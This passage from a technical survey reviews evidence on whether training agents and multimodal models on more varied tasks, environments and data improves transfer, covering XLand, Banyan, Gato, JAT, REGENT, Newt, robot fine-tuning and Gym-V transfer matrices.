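| XLand training, 30 minutes of practice | 77% |

Training in XLand taught the agent something useful for these tasks. But the comparison is with an untrained network, so it can't show whether training on 700,000 games helped more than training on 7,000 would have. Performance also depended on which games the agent practised, falling by about 65% when the researchers removed the procedure that picked tasks of suitable difficulty.

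A later DeepMind project did compare different numbers of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent for an expanded XLand in which each game has its own rules for transforming objects. In one game, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. These rules can be hidden from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights stay fixed.

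DeepMind's team trained agents on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks and tested them on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Agents trained on the larger pool did better, and the advantage was greater for the larger of two networks. The team infers that large networks are especially prone to overfitting smaller pools, even one of 200 million tasks.

Those totals overstate the variety, however, because each task pairs one world with one game. The smaller pool has 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger one has 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The number of tasks therefore grew 125-fold, while the numbers of worlds and games each grew only about tenfold.

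### Separating three kinds of variety

XLand varies the terrain, the objects and the goals together, so its results can't show which kind of variety helps. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler world, Banyan, to separate them. The agent moves around a small grid, picking up coloured shapes and combining or transforming them to make a goal object. A fixed table determines what each combination produces. The agent sees the grid and the goal but not the recipe, which it has to learn.

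The experimenters can vary three things independently:

- The *layout* is the arrangement of walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The *object assignment* determines which objects fill the places in the recipe.
- The *topology* is the recipe's structure of sub-goals. Combining A with B, then adding C and finally D, is one topology. Making one product from A and B and another from C and D, then combining the two products, is a different one.

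To measure what happens when the tasks change, Seth and colleagues define a *transfer gap*. Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on be successive sets of tasks (strictly, distributions over tasks), and let *S* be the agent's success rate. Then

Δᵢ = *S*_start(*d*ᵢ) − *S*_end(*d*ᵢ₋₁).

An agent that finishes one set with 80% success and starts the next with 50% has a gap of −0.3. A gap of zero means its success rate did not drop. Like the generalization gap, this measure has to be read alongside the success rates.

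In the simplest experiment, agents trained for 100 million steps on one set of versions of the world and then moved to another set. The first set had between 1 and 10,000 layouts or object assignments, or between 1 and 256 topologies. The second always had 10,000 new layouts or object assignments, or 256 new topologies. As the first set became more varied, the gap in performance between the two sets shrank towards zero. This happened for layouts, object assignments and topologies, and with two learning algorithms. Extra practice can't explain the improvement, because the number of training steps stayed the same.

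Topology had a further effect. Seth and colleagues also measured *backward transfer*, the change in success on an old set after training on a newer one:

*B*(*k*, *i*) = *S*_end(*dᵢ*; *k*) − *S*_end(*dᵢ*; *i*)

Here *S*_end(*dᵢ*; *k*) is success on set *i* after the agent finishes training on set *k*. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Varying layouts or objects made no visible difference to backward transfer, but varying topologies improved it markedly.

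The likely reason is that an agent can reuse a recipe's order of steps when the walls move or other objects take the same places, but a new topology needs a new order. An agent that practises many topologies therefore has to learn more about how steps fit together, and practising new ones can improve how it handles the old ones. Adding a thousand layouts would therefore teach an agent different things from adding a thousand topologies, even though both would raise the task count by the same amount.

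Seth and colleagues repeated the experiment in PointMass, where the agent glides through a small arena and picks up objects by touching them. When they raised the number of object assignments from 1 to 1,000, backward transfer improved from about −0.8 to about zero, but the transfer gap shrank only from about −0.95 to −0.5. Variety helped here too, but even the agent trained on 1,000 assignments had a success rate about 50 percentage points lower when the tasks changed.

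### When the tasks keep changing

The next experiment trained agents on ten sets of tasks in turn, with 100 million steps on each. Every set had *n* new topologies and *n* new layouts, giving *n*² combinations at the greatest recipe depth. With *n* = 16, the agents kept improving, from 69% success at the end of the first set to 94% at the end of the tenth. With *n* = 256, their success hardly dropped when they moved to a new set, but they then learned little more, going from 79% at the end of the third set to 81% at the end of the tenth. Beyond *n* = 16, each doubling of *n* lowered the final score.

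Meanwhile, the broadest agents got better at the first set after they stopped practising it. Their success rate rose from 77% when they left it to 93% by the end of the sequence. Seth and colleagues conclude that the networks kept learning what the sets had in common but became worse at learning what was particular to each new set.

Part of the difference between narrow and broad training comes simply from differences in the tests and in training time per combination. An agent with *n* = 256 faces a much larger tenth set, so the final scores come from different tests. Agents with less to learn also have more time to specialize, because 100 million steps allow about 390,000 for each of 256 combinations but only about 1,500 for each of 65,536.

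But limited practice can't easily explain why the broadest agents ended up at 93% on the first set and 81% on the tenth. The two sets were the same size, and the agents had just finished practising the tenth. Seth and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, a version of "primacy bias", in which the features a network learns first constrain what it learns later.

The researchers tried enlarging the network, using a transformer as its memory, resetting its least useful units during training, and having it revisit earlier sets. None of these restored steady improvement at high diversity. Giving each set its own output layer didn't either, and it also removed the benefit to the first set. They tried the remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work.

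The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, the simulated physics puzzles on which broad training had helped agents learn hopping and walking levels. In every puzzle, the goal is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Agents trained on 256 random puzzles per set kept improving across ten sets, while those trained on 65,536 per set levelled off. By the end of the sequence, success on the first set had fallen for agents trained on fewer puzzles per set and risen for those trained on the most.

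Kinetix has no recipes, so the effect doesn't depend on Banyan's tidy structure. Still, both worlds are small, each condition typically had three training runs, and the plateau concerns agents whose weights keep changing. Breadth still gives an agent a better start on new tasks, but the plateau suggests that an agent can start well without learning quickly afterwards.

### Learning from recordings

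All these agents gathered their own experience. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks on fixed recordings of teams of agents. They used four simulated environments, including a robot warehouse and a combat game. Each task was a particular configuration of an environment, such as a warehouse layout with a certain number of robots. They trained the networks on 5 to 10 tasks per environment, then tested them on other configurations without further training.

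Networks trained on several tasks did better on the held-out tasks than networks trained on one. Averaged over three learning methods, scores were 5.4 times higher in the warehouse, 3.2 times in the combat game, 2.9 times in a game of connecting points on a grid and 1.3 times in a foraging game. As tasks were added, the improvement generally levelled off eventually, and one method got worse in the foraging game. In the warehouse, adding training tasks lowered scores on the training tasks but raised scores on new tasks.

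More tasks also meant more recordings, so Hidaoui and colleagues checked whether the amount of data was responsible. In the warehouse, they added recordings without adding tasks. Scores on the training tasks improved, but scores on new tasks levelled off. Enlarging the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved both sets of scores.

They also prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy on a new task:

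*shortfall* ≤ *ε* + 2*L* · (*distance to the nearest training task*)

Here *ε* is the largest shortfall on any training task, and *L* limits how much any policy's score can change per unit of distance between tasks. The proof substitutes the nearest training task for the new one. This changes the scores of the trained policy and the new task's best policy by at most *L* times the distance each, which gives the factor of two.

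The bound doesn't include the number of training tasks. Adding a task helps only if it is closer to the new task than every earlier one, so adding near-copies of earlier tasks would achieve nothing. This could also explain the levelling off, which Hidaoui and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their networks. In the grid-connecting game, their rough measure of coverage also flattened early, because the first few training tasks already resembled the test tasks.

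The bound assumes that each policy gets similar scores on similar tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a small edit abruptly changes a task's structure. For example, adding a single wall can block the only route to a shelf.

### Where the generator stops

XLand's generator never creates a pit without a way out. When Stooke and colleagues placed an object on the far side of such a pit, their agents fell in and stayed there. Something true of all 700,000 training games can become a false assumption in a new one, though a person who had seen only escapable pits might make the same mistake.

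The generator also never creates an upper floor without a ramp. In one world with such a floor, an agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. This was a success outside the training distribution, though it may have come more from a habit of throwing things around than from a plan. When a task required several ramps, the agents failed. AdA also failed a task that human players solved. The task required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in AdA's training.

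Agents in this research succeed mostly on new instances, such as another maze, and on new tasks that recombine familiar parts, such as another XLand goal or Banyan recipe. The evidence that variety helps with these is strong, because the experimenters controlled the training and often held the amount of practice fixed. AdA comes closest to facing a new environment, since its test games can have transformation rules that were not in its training. But those rules follow the same format as the training rules, and the controls, camera and physics stay the same. Banyan's agents never face a new table of combinations, and Hidaoui and colleagues leave transfer between their four environments to future work.

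An agent that can handle any level a generator produces may still be unable to play a game with different rules or controls, let alone work in a new domain. Adding levels from the same generator can't settle whether it can do either.

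## Control agents trained on hundreds of unrelated tasks

One way to get past the limits of a single generator is to train one network on tasks from many separate games, simulators and robots. Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was an early attempt. Later agents have surpassed it, but it is still useful to examine because Reed and colleagues tested how much training on many tasks helped with tasks left out of training.

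Most published scores for agents like Gato are for tasks the agents trained on, so the scores measure how many skills one network can learn at once, not how well those skills transfer to new tasks.

### What Gato learned

Gato converts text, images, button presses and robot movements into one sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. The network, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action. It learned control mostly by imitating recordings of specialist RL agents, and Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert score.

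The paper reports 604 tasks, but the tasks in its table of control data add up to 596. The other eight are probably datasets of text and images.

| Domain | Control tasks | Share of training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| DM Lab (navigation in 3D worlds) | 254 | 9% |
| DM Control Suite, four versions (moving simulated bodies) | 110 | 18% |
| Atari games, two sets | 79 | 20% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9% |
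| Meta-World (a simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9% |
| Modular RL (walking with different bodies) | 38 | 8% |
| Procgen games | 16 | 5% |
| Block stacking, Sokoban and others | 8 | 7% |

Text and images supplied the remaining 15% of the sequences. The control tasks are less varied than you would expect from their number, since DM Lab and the Control Suite account for 61% of them. The total also depends on how tasks are counted. Each Procgen game counts as one task, no matter how many levels its generator can produce, while the Control Suite appears in four versions, one of which gives the agent images of the scene.

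Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's performance. It scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. In Meta-World it scored above 50 on 44 of the 45 tasks, but above 90 on only three. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design and size only on 51 Atari games. This specialist beat the average human in 44 of them, and in the other seven the agents that supplied its training data had not reached human level either. The difference between 44 and Gato's 23 may reflect interference from the other tasks, but the specialist probably also had far more Atari practice, because the 51 games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training sequences.

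### Four tasks left out of training

Reed and colleagues held out one task from each of four domains: swinging up a pole attached to a cart (Control Suite), an assembly task for a robot arm (Meta-World), collecting apples (DM Lab) and Boxing (Atari). They had hoped to teach Gato a new task by putting a demonstration in its prompt. But the prompt holds only 1,024 tokens and a single image can take more than a hundred, so it often fits only a few moments of a demonstration. Early tests of this method in new environments showed no significant benefit.

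They therefore fine-tuned the network on a limited number of demonstrations of the held-out task. To save computing power, they used a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the data, pretraining on data from the held-out task's domain, pretraining on text and images without any control data, and no pretraining.

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
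|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No better than no pretraining |
| Assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples | No better than same domain only | Close to the maximum score | Better than no pretraining |
| Boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

Comparing the first two columns shows the effect of the extra breadth. It helped with the pole and with assembly, although the all-data network also had many more recordings to learn from. With the apples, pretraining on DM Lab alone came close to the maximum reward of 19, so other data could hardly have raised the score. In Boxing, a randomly initialized network seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

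The first three held-out tasks had new goals but fairly familiar rules. For example, the Control Suite includes other tasks with a pole on a cart. Atari games differ much more from each other in their rules, graphics and controls, so Boxing was closer to a new environment.

Another experiment used a real robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the arm placed a red block on a blue one. The new task was to place the blue block on a green one, with block shapes that were also missing from the pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations that people recorded in 2 hours and 45 minutes, plus some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task usually moved towards the blue block but completed a stable stack in only 0.5% of attempts.

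This is strong evidence that Gato's earlier training helped with the new task, but not that the variety of that training helped. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 recordings of the same arm stacking blocks, and on many more in simulation. The Atari games and image captions in its training data may have added no further benefit.

### Why earlier training did not help with Boxing

Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. More recent work shows that unfamiliar images can be a serious obstacle. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model (a network that predicts what an agent will see after each action) on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks and held out ten others.

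The part of the network that compresses and redraws images scored well on familiar tasks, at 38.3 decibels, but only 17.3 on held-out tasks. Each 10-decibel drop means ten times as much squared error, so the error was over a hundred times larger on the held-out tasks. Four image encoders that other groups had trained on far larger collections showed almost no drop. Training on 200 tasks therefore did not enable this network to handle images in general.

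Fine-tuning on only 50 recordings per task restored the score on the held-out tasks to between 34.7 and 37.1, depending on the kind of play in the recordings. But the image component had to be fine-tuned too. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the component that predicts what happens next, using recordings of random play, its predictions were worse than repeating the last frame.

This supports the visual explanation only in part. The Atari-only version of Gato had learned from dozens of other games with similar graphics, but it did no better at Boxing than an untrained network. Unfamiliar images can explain why pretraining gave no head start, but not as readily why it did harm. The harm could also come from conflicts between image-based environments during training, or from differences in controls and strategy. Earlier research on transfer between Atari games, which Reed and colleagues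 cite, found that all these differences made transfer difficult.

Limited network capacity is another possible explanation. The Atari specialist's results suggest that even the full-sized Gato was too small to learn all its tasks well, and the held-out tests used a network less than a third of that size. In simulated block stacking, larger versions also tended to need fewer episodes to adapt. But the Atari-only network had far fewer tasks to learn, and it still did not learn Boxing any better.

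Imitation is a weaker explanation. It can't account for the differences between the networks in the comparison, because all of them learned by imitation, including the one with no training before Boxing. It might still limit what networks learn from broad training, because recordings of expert play contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

There may also be little to explain, because each domain had only one held-out task and another Atari game might have given the opposite result.

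### An open reproduction, and a method that copies

DeepMind never released Gato. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, built JAT, a similar but open agent with about a sixth as many parameters. On its training tasks, JAT averaged 99% of the expert score in BabyAI and 66% in Meta-World, but only 14% in Atari. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results.

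JAT failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. All Meta-World tasks have the same kinds of observations and actions, so the agent may not have been able to tell which one it was supposed to do. Gallouédec and colleagues also had trouble balancing tasks that differ in difficulty, amount of data and the precision they require, and they set each task's weight by hand. They tested JAT only on tasks it had trained on, and said they knew of no work that demonstrated transfer across domains.

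In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tested JAT in unseen environments. Fine-tuning it on a few demonstrations did not meaningfully improve its performance. They also tried a method that takes a few demonstrations from the new environment, finds the recorded moment most like the current one, and repeats the action taken then. This method uses no pretraining on other environments and no neural network to choose actions, yet it matched or outperformed the leading generalist agents across a range of robot tasks and games.

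This result is a useful baseline because an agent that does fairly well on a new task after receiving demonstrations may only be doing what a simple copying rule could do.

Sridhar and colleagues built a new agent, REGENT, around the same rule. It retrieves the 19 most similar recorded moments and gives them to a transformer, which proposes an action. The agent then mixes this proposal with the action from the closest match:

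*action* = *w* · (*recorded action*) + (1 − *w*) · (*transformer's action*), with *w* = exp(−10*d*)

Here *d* is the distance to the closest match, on a scale from 0 to 1. When *d* = 0, the agent copies the recording exactly. At *d* = 0.1 the recording still has a weight of 37%, but at *d* = 0.5 the transformer decides almost alone. (Where the actions are separate choices, such as buttons, the formula mixes probabilities.)

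REGENT trained on 145 environments from the same domains as JAT, with a fifth to a tenth as much data from each. In unseen environments it outperformed JAT without any fine-tuning, even when JAT had been fine-tuned on demonstrations. The number of training environments can't explain this advantage. A more likely reason is that REGENT was trained to use examples from whatever environment it was in, a skill it could also apply in a new one.

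### One network against many specialists

Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) worked on the interference that appeared in Gato's Atari scores. In *One Model for All Tasks*, they trained networks by RL on several Atari games at once. An existing design, UniZero, learned Pong steadily when trained on eight games. In the harder game Seaquest, its performance improved at first and then collapsed, while a growing share of the network's units became inactive.

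Part of the trouble is that each task pulls the shared weights in its own direction. If *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* are the gradients of the errors on two tasks, they conflict when

cos(*gᵢ*, *gⱼ*) < 0,

meaning that a small step that reduces the error on one task increases it on the other. Pu and colleagues' new agent, ScaleZero, sends different inputs through different groups of weights, called experts, so that tasks interfere less.

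They compared one ScaleZero network with 26 separate UniZero agents, each trained on a single game. In the scores below, 1 is human level.

| Agent | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 single-game UniZero agents | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero network for all games | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero network for all games | 0.39 | 0.16 |

ScaleZero's mean is slightly higher than the specialists', but its median is lower. Pu and colleagues see the higher mean as evidence of positive transfer between games. However, ScaleZero differs from the specialists in design as well as training. The agents in the two UniZero rows share the same basic design, and for them joint training lowered both the mean and the median.

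On 18 Control Suite tasks, the pattern was reversed. ScaleZero had a slightly lower mean than the specialists and a slightly higher median. The specialists scored higher on 11 tasks, ScaleZero on five, and they tied on two. One network can thus come close to a collection of specialists on the tasks it was trained on, but none of these scores involve a held-out task.

### Two hundred tasks and reinforcement learning

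Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, assembled 200 tasks from ten domains, including 49 from Meta-World, 36 from another robot simulator and 27 Atari games. Hansen and Wang later trained their video-predicting model on the same 200 tasks. Each task comes with a written instruction, which helps with the problem JAT had in telling tasks apart.

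Their agent, Newt, first learns from a few demonstrations of each task and then practises all 200 with reinforcement learning. It plans by predicting the results of possible actions. Hansen and colleagues report that Newt adapts quickly to unseen tasks with fine-tuning. They don't expect it to generalize reliably to new tasks without fine-tuning, according to their model card, which AlphaNeural reproduces.

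*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, a simpler agent. Like Newt, MR.Q learns to predict what will happen next and what reward will follow, but it uses these predictions only to learn better features, not to plan. Both agents trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps. MR.Q learned faster, but the two agents' final scores on those tasks were similar.

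The researchers then tested both agents on 28 held-out tasks and fine-tuned them on each one separately. On a scale where the maximum is about 1, the average scores were:

| Practice on the held-out task | Newt | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |

By the end, MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Since both agents had trained on the same 200 tasks, the difference must come from how they learned. The comparison didn't include an untrained agent, so the scores don't measure how much either one gained from its earlier training.

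The zero-shot scores are close to chance. On Hansen and Wang's ten held-out tasks, their world model scored 0.276 without any practice when they used it for planning, while an agent that acted at random scored 0.118. This is some evidence of zero-shot transfer, although random play is an easy baseline to beat.

The fine-tuning data also made a large difference. Fine-tuning on 50 expert recordings per task raised the model's score to 0.362, but fine-tuning on 50 recordings of random play lowered it to 0.228. A broadly trained model can therefore get worse at a new task if it is fine-tuned on uninformative data.

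### Related and unrelated robot tasks

None of these comparisons varied the number of training tasks while keeping the agent the same. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started with π0.5, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions, and tested whether further practice on many tasks would also improve it on tasks it hadn't practised.

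The researchers compared three ways of learning from practice. In the first, the model imitates its own successful attempts. The other two use a *critic*, a second network that learns to estimate how well each action will turn out. In the second, the model stays unchanged and the critic picks the best of 32 actions it proposes. In the third, the model is trained towards actions that the critic rates highly.

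In the first set of experiments, every task was to pick up a household object. The training sets ranged from one task to 144, covering up to 12 objects in 12 scenes each. Training on a single task made the model worse with unfamiliar objects. Training on more tasks reversed this, at least for the methods that used a critic. Success rates rose above the original model's by as much as 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects, and 39 points with new objects. Imitation produced much smaller gains, so the training method affected transfer in these experiments.

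Training on more tasks also gave the robot more practice in total, because it made 20 attempts at each task in every round. But more attempts per task didn't help much, which suggests that variety was important. The kind of variety mattered too. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly improved performance on new objects, while training with more objects helped with both new objects and new scenes. This may be because an unfamiliar object can need a different grip, which the robot doesn't learn by handling the same object in different scenes.

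Korniak and colleagues then used up to 64 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of only loosely related tasks. Its held-out tasks often involve different objects, movements and goals from the training tasks. This time, training on more tasks did not help the model generalize to unseen ones. Imitation improved performance on the training tasks but made the model substantially worse on the held-out ones. Choosing actions with a critic did little harm, but with 64 tasks it barely improved performance even on the training tasks, so the model had hardly any new skill to transfer.

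The two sets differ in more than how closely related their tasks are, so comparing them is not a controlled test of relatedness. On LIBERO, Korniak and colleagues also didn't try their strongest method, which trains the model towards actions the critic rates highly. That method, or a much larger number of tasks, might still produce some transfer.

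## Models trained on text, images and actions together

Developers can also broaden training by adding a *modality*, a kind of data such as text, images, speech or robot actions. Gato was trained on several modalities, but pretraining on only its text and image data helped with just one of four held-out control tasks. Later research has measured more carefully whether one modality helps another, but much of it tests how well a network predicts new examples of the kinds of data it trained on, so it covers new instances more often than new tasks.

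### When two kinds of data stop competing

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with text, speech, images, code and other data. They were looking for a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a network's loss (its average prediction error) from its size and the amount of training data. For a network with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens of one modality, the law is

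*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *E* is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. For a network that trains on equal amounts of modalities *i* and *j*, the law becomes

*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) = ½[*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ) + *L*(*N*, *D*ⱼ)] − *C* + *A*′/*N*ᵅ + *B*′/(*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ)ᵝ,

where *A*′, *B*′ and the exponents are specific to the pair. The part in square brackets, once halved, is the average loss of two separate networks of the same size, one for each modality. *C* is the most that the two modalities can gain from having something in common, and the last two terms are the cost of making them share a network. Joint training beats separate training when

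*C* > *A*′/*N*ᵅ + *B*′/(*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ)ᵝ.

Aghajanyan and colleagues use the term "competition barrier" for the point where the two sides are equal. For speech and text, they predicted that reaching it with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

The prediction succeeded, but part of the optimism comes from the formula itself. *C* is a constant and the penalties shrink towards zero with scale, so any pair with a positive *C* must cross the barrier at some scale. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) also traces the barrier to this constant. Because the law averages the two modalities, a large gain in speech could hide a loss in text.

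Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured each direction separately, in 268 experiments with text, images and audio. In their law, the other modalities change how much the data for modality *m* is worth:

*effective data for m* = *Dₘ* · exp(Σₖ *v*(*k*→*m*) *hₖ*)

Here *hₖ* is modality *k*'s share of the training data, and *v*(*k*→*m*) is the strength of its effect on *m*. The effect of text on images is −0.583, so if half the data is text, the image data is worth only exp(−0.29), or about 75%, of its actual amount. Images interfere with text about as much as text interferes with images, and they interfere more with audio. Audio has no reliable effect on text or images.

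The result for images changed when Khandelwal and colleagues separated captioning from generation. Text helped the network caption images (+0.400) but interfered with generating them (−0.716). If half the data were text, captioning data would be worth 22% more and generation data 30% less. Part of the gain in captioning may come from knowing how people word captions, because the test measures how well the network predicts the caption's words. The law also has a separate term for competition over the network's parameters, which hurt all three modalities.

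### Understanding images and generating them

The same two abilities can help or hurt each other depending on which weights they share. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, started from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained versions of it to answer questions about images, to generate images, or to do both, for 210,000 steps each. In one design, all the data passed through the same weights. In another, text used the language model's weights and images used a new set. The scores below are for training on one ability alone, then on both:

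| Test | Shared weights | Separate weights for images |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about space and visual detail | 60.7 → 61.8 | 59.5 → 57.5 |
| Questions about text in images | 72.0 → 72.1 | 66.8 → 62.1 |
| Generated image matches the request | 51.2 → 51.0 | 57.6 → 63.5 |
| Predicted human preference for the image | 7.05 → 5.92 | 7.72 → 7.97 |

With shared weights, joint training helped understanding slightly and made the generated images worse. With separate weights for images, the effects were reversed. Wu and colleagues then built a third design, which uses the language model's weights for understanding images and separate weights for generating them. After joint training, it beat every score in the table from models trained for one ability, though only barely on text in images. Its training also included an extra task, reconstructing partly hidden images, so the design may not explain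 all of the improvement.

They also tested whether a model learns more from generating images than from the same data in words. Adding the drawing and editing of diagrams to a model's training on geometry problems raised its accuracy on one geometry test from 59.9% to 65.4%. When they turned the same examples into writing tasks, in which the model described the diagrams and edits, it reached 63.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on drawing. But on a broader mathematics test, drawing raised the score from 60.1% to 63.2%, while the writing tasks lowered it to 59.1%.

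Wu and colleagues also found that learning each of the two abilities improved the other when both relied on the same knowledge. For example, a model that learned both to answer questions about 3D scenes and to generate views of them improved on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding, and its average score rose from 57.2 to 59.0.

Other studies have mixed results on which ability helps the other. According to *UMM-JEPA* (2026), recent controlled studies show that learning to understand images helps generation, but learning to generate them doesn't consistently help understanding. Zhang (2025), in *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, found that adding data for one ability could at first improve the other, but could make it worse if the data became too imbalanced.

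### Replacing task data with other data

All of Wu and colleagues' models began with a pretrained language model, which makes it hard to tell what the new training added. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by training their networks from random starting weights. To test the effect of breadth, they also fixed the total amount of data at 100 billion tokens. One network trained only on questions about images. The others trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of either text, captioned images or video. After fine-tuning on image questions, every network trained on a mixture did better than the specialized network, which had seen five times as much data for the task before fine-tuning.

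Tong and colleagues found a similar effect when networks had to predict what a mobile robot would see after a given movement. The researchers used these predictions to plan routes. Adding 50 billion tokens of general data to 50 billion tokens of robot recordings improved the routes more than doubling the robot recordings did. Of the general data, video helped most. In a further test with 200 billion tokens in total, robot recordings needed to be only about 1% of the data for competitive performance.

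This is good evidence that varied data can replace much of the data for a particular task. But every network was trained on some data from the target task, so the experiments don't show how well a network would do on a task left out of training. The networks also normally received images through SigLIP 2, an image encoder already trained on other data, so they didn't learn to process images from scratch.

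A few examples hint at zero-shot transfer. The robot recordings describe movements as numbers, but the network also generated plausible video in response to commands in words, such as "get out of the shadow!"

Adding images to the training data barely affected how well these networks predicted text, and adding text improved the images they generated. Khandelwal and colleagues, however, found interference in both cases. The studies differ in how they represent images and in how much of the network the modalities share, and neither study shows which difference explains why their results differ.

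### A transfer matrix for visual puzzles

Experiments with agents can test transfer to unseen environments more directly. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 environments that present games and puzzles as images. They trained a vision-language model by RL on one of six puzzle categories at a time, holding out two environments from each category. They then tested each trained model on the held-out environments from all six categories.

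The result is a *transfer matrix*, in which each row is a training category and each column a test category. The entries give the change in score, in percentage points, from the model before this training:

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
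| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

To compare training categories, Meng and colleagues add up the improvements in each row and ignore the losses. If Δ(*s*→*t*) is the change on test category *t* after training on category *s*, the *transfer breadth* of *s* is

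*B*(*s*) = Σₜ max(0, Δ(*s*→*t*)).

Cognition, which includes mental rotation and completing patterns, has the highest total, at 33.1, and geometry has the lowest, at 17.1. Meng and colleagues suggest that cognition tasks draw on varied skills, while many geometry tasks only require the model to estimate a number from a picture. Learning to estimate could also explain why geometry training lowered the score on algorithmic tasks, which have to be worked through step by step, from 3.6% to 2.5%. But that drop is small, and the puzzle score fell more, from 7.5% to 4.1%.

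The formula has a weakness as a measure of transfer, because it includes each category's improvement on itself. Without those improvements, cognition falls from first to fifth, with 16.4 points. This ranking is partly unfair to cognition, because it still counts the other categories' gains on the cognition test, which was the easiest test for most of them to improve. Geometry comes last either way, but it also had the fewest training environments, six, so the matrix can't show whether it did poorly because its environments were similar or because there were few of them.

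### When more environments make an agent worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, took 200 visual environments from Gym-V and a similar collection and set aside 30 for testing. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, on progressively larger sets of the rest. Each environment supplied 256 training examples, so adding environments didn't reduce the training on any of them.

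Success on new instances of the training environments peaked at 66.3%, when the model was trained on 40 environments. Success on unseen environments peaked at 36.4%, with 60 training environments. With 160, the two scores fell to 42.1% and 23.6%, even though the model had far more training in total.

More environments don't always help, but the peaks at 40 and 60 may not apply to other models or collections. Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so the decline could come from the particular environments that Zhu and colleagues added last. A larger model might also have benefited from more environments.

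One possible cause is that the environments interfere with each other. To test whether images make this interference worse, the researchers prepared six environments in two versions with the same rules, one showing images and the other describing them in text. For each version, they trained one model on each environment and another on all six together.

| Version | Separate models | One model for all six | Relative change |
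|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | −10.7% |

These losses are interference rather than negative transfer, the term Zhu and colleagues use, because the tests cover the same environments as the training. All the runs had the same total budget, so the joint model had less practice on each environment than the separate models did. This was true of both versions, but it may do more harm when a task takes longer to learn. Almost half of the total loss with images came from one environment, a small sudoku.

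For some pairs of environments, training on one improved scores on the other. In the image version, training a model to rotate a grid of numbers raised its score on reading a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%. Training on the spiral task itself raised the score to only 43.5%, so the two environments were almost the same task for this model.

### How gradients can conflict

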